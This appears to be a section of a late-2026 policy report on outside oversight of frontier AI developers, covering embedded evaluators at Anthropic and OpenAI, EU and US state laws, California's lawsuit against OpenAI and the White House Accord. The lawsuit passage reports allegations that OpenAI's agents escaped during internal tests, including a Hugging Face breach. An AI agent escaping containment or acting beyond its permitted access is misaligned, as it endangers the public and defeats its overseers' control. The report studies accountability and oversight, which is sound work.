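### Letting outside evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei promised that the evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

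Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others in the field had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings. They say the evaluated company should not own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it. They also want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and evaluators to be able to disclose what access they got.

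Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, in the negotiations that followed the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

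A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what was redacted.

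Other evaluators get less generous terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

METR's November assessment provides some evidence that Anthropic is keeping its promise. The assessment criticized the company's public risk report, which was awkward for a company preparing a stock-market listing, but Anthropic did not stop its publication. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version in line with its comments. An outside check can therefore change what a company publishes. The pledge has led to independent checking by one evaluator, but the November assessment is so heavily redacted that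 readers still can't check the reasoning for themselves.

OpenAI's November pilots with four outside organisations differ from Altman's promise most clearly in contact with staff:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data and records, as the assessment requires |
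| Conversations with staff | Details not public | Freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Power over the report | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information; claims based on conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no industry standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

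A company can defend the restrictions because it has real secrets to protect, but an approved list also lets managers decide which employees can easily raise a concern. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may make employees more cautious either way.

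The role of Goodfire, another of the four, also fits badly with the evaluators' minimum terms. OpenAI says Goodfire's work on the internals of its models is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be valuable, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

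By the end of November, OpenAI had carried out part of its pledge. It had chosen credible partners and agreed to let them publish, but had not given them employee-like access. The results will also take time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. If both began in mid-November, Transluce's would finish around the end of December and Apollo's around the middle of March.

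Even under good terms, evaluators depend on the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR was able to assess DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without the developers' involvement because anyone can download those models, which isn't true of unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Unless a law guarantees access, an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill can no longer examine that company's most dangerous systems.

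### Laws on frontier models

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 matched the first, 3% of its revenue for the year would be about $1 billion.

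These powers were only four months old at the start of December. The AI Office can ask a company for documents without announcing it, so a lack of public cases would not prove that the office had done nothing. A fine or an order to withdraw a model would be much better evidence that the EU is willing to use its powers. The EU has published rules and can enforce them, but it has yet to show that it will take either step against a large developer.

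California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

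SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties, which makes a published framework much more valuable. But it also exposes companies to more legal risk if their promises are specific. A company that promises monthly tests breaks the law if it skips one, whereas it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to contain certain concrete commitments, such as test dates and the names of people who can stop a training run.

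New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) reports. Developers had to start registering in November 2026. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish how they manage severe risks. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state law. OpenAI argues that these state laws share common requirements, which Congress should adopt nationally.

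Most of what these state laws require is disclosure. The EU's rules contain more that looks ahead:

| Measure | Looks ahead | Requires disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Companies that sign the code estimate when the next risk tier will arrive and allow a safety margin; the AI Office can order a model off the market | Frameworks and reports go to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Companies must assess models against thresholds, but choose the thresholds themselves | Frameworks and incident reports |
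| New York's RAISE Act | Companies must plan for severe risks, mostly in their own terms | Safety protocols and incident reports |
| White House Accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | No legal duty |

Disclosure can still prevent harm if somebody reads the documents in time and has the power to act on them. None of the state laws gives an official the AI Office's power to order a dangerous model off the market.

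A federal law could strengthen these rules or remove them. OpenAI proposed one in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it clause by clause. The proposal would require a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before release. But the agency could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The law would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan's main worry is that Congress could abolish the state rules at once, while the agency might need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control, and until then neither system would work. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

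### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the same day the company announced its outside assessors. The front page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 mainly punishes companies for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking their own frameworks, whereas a nuisance claim can target dangerous conduct directly.

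California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off while experimenting, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to the technical reports it published and the safeguards it added.

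California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order would govern future conduct, even though the laws behind it are old and the case is about a past event. A court could, for instance, require monitoring of every internal test and appoint someone to confirm that it happens.

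Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, companies could face legal consequences for breaking voluntary promises even where no AI law applies. That would make such promises more trustworthy, but it would also give company lawyers good reason to advise making fewer.

A state can also demand evidence that an embedded evaluator has to negotiate for, and Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's complaint that the company had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. The suit may take years, but it is the clearest case of a government acting against a frontier developer over the safety of its internal tests. It will cost the state money and may lose it some goodwill from an industry that helped turn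 its budget deficit into a surplus.

### Agreements between governments and companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, a board committee and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their evaluator programmes to the accord. OpenAI said the new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

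The accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman had promised two weeks earlier. A company can partner with an outside evaluator without giving it employee-level access, so OpenAI may be keeping the accord while falling short of its chief executive's pledge. Anyone checking a company's record should write down the exact wording and date of each promise, because a later, weaker version is easier to fulfil.

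The United States and China have promised even less. In September they agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on very powerful AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could save days in an emergency like the Hugging Face breach if both sides use it quickly. It will face its first serious test when one government has to report a failure to the other that it would rather keep secret.
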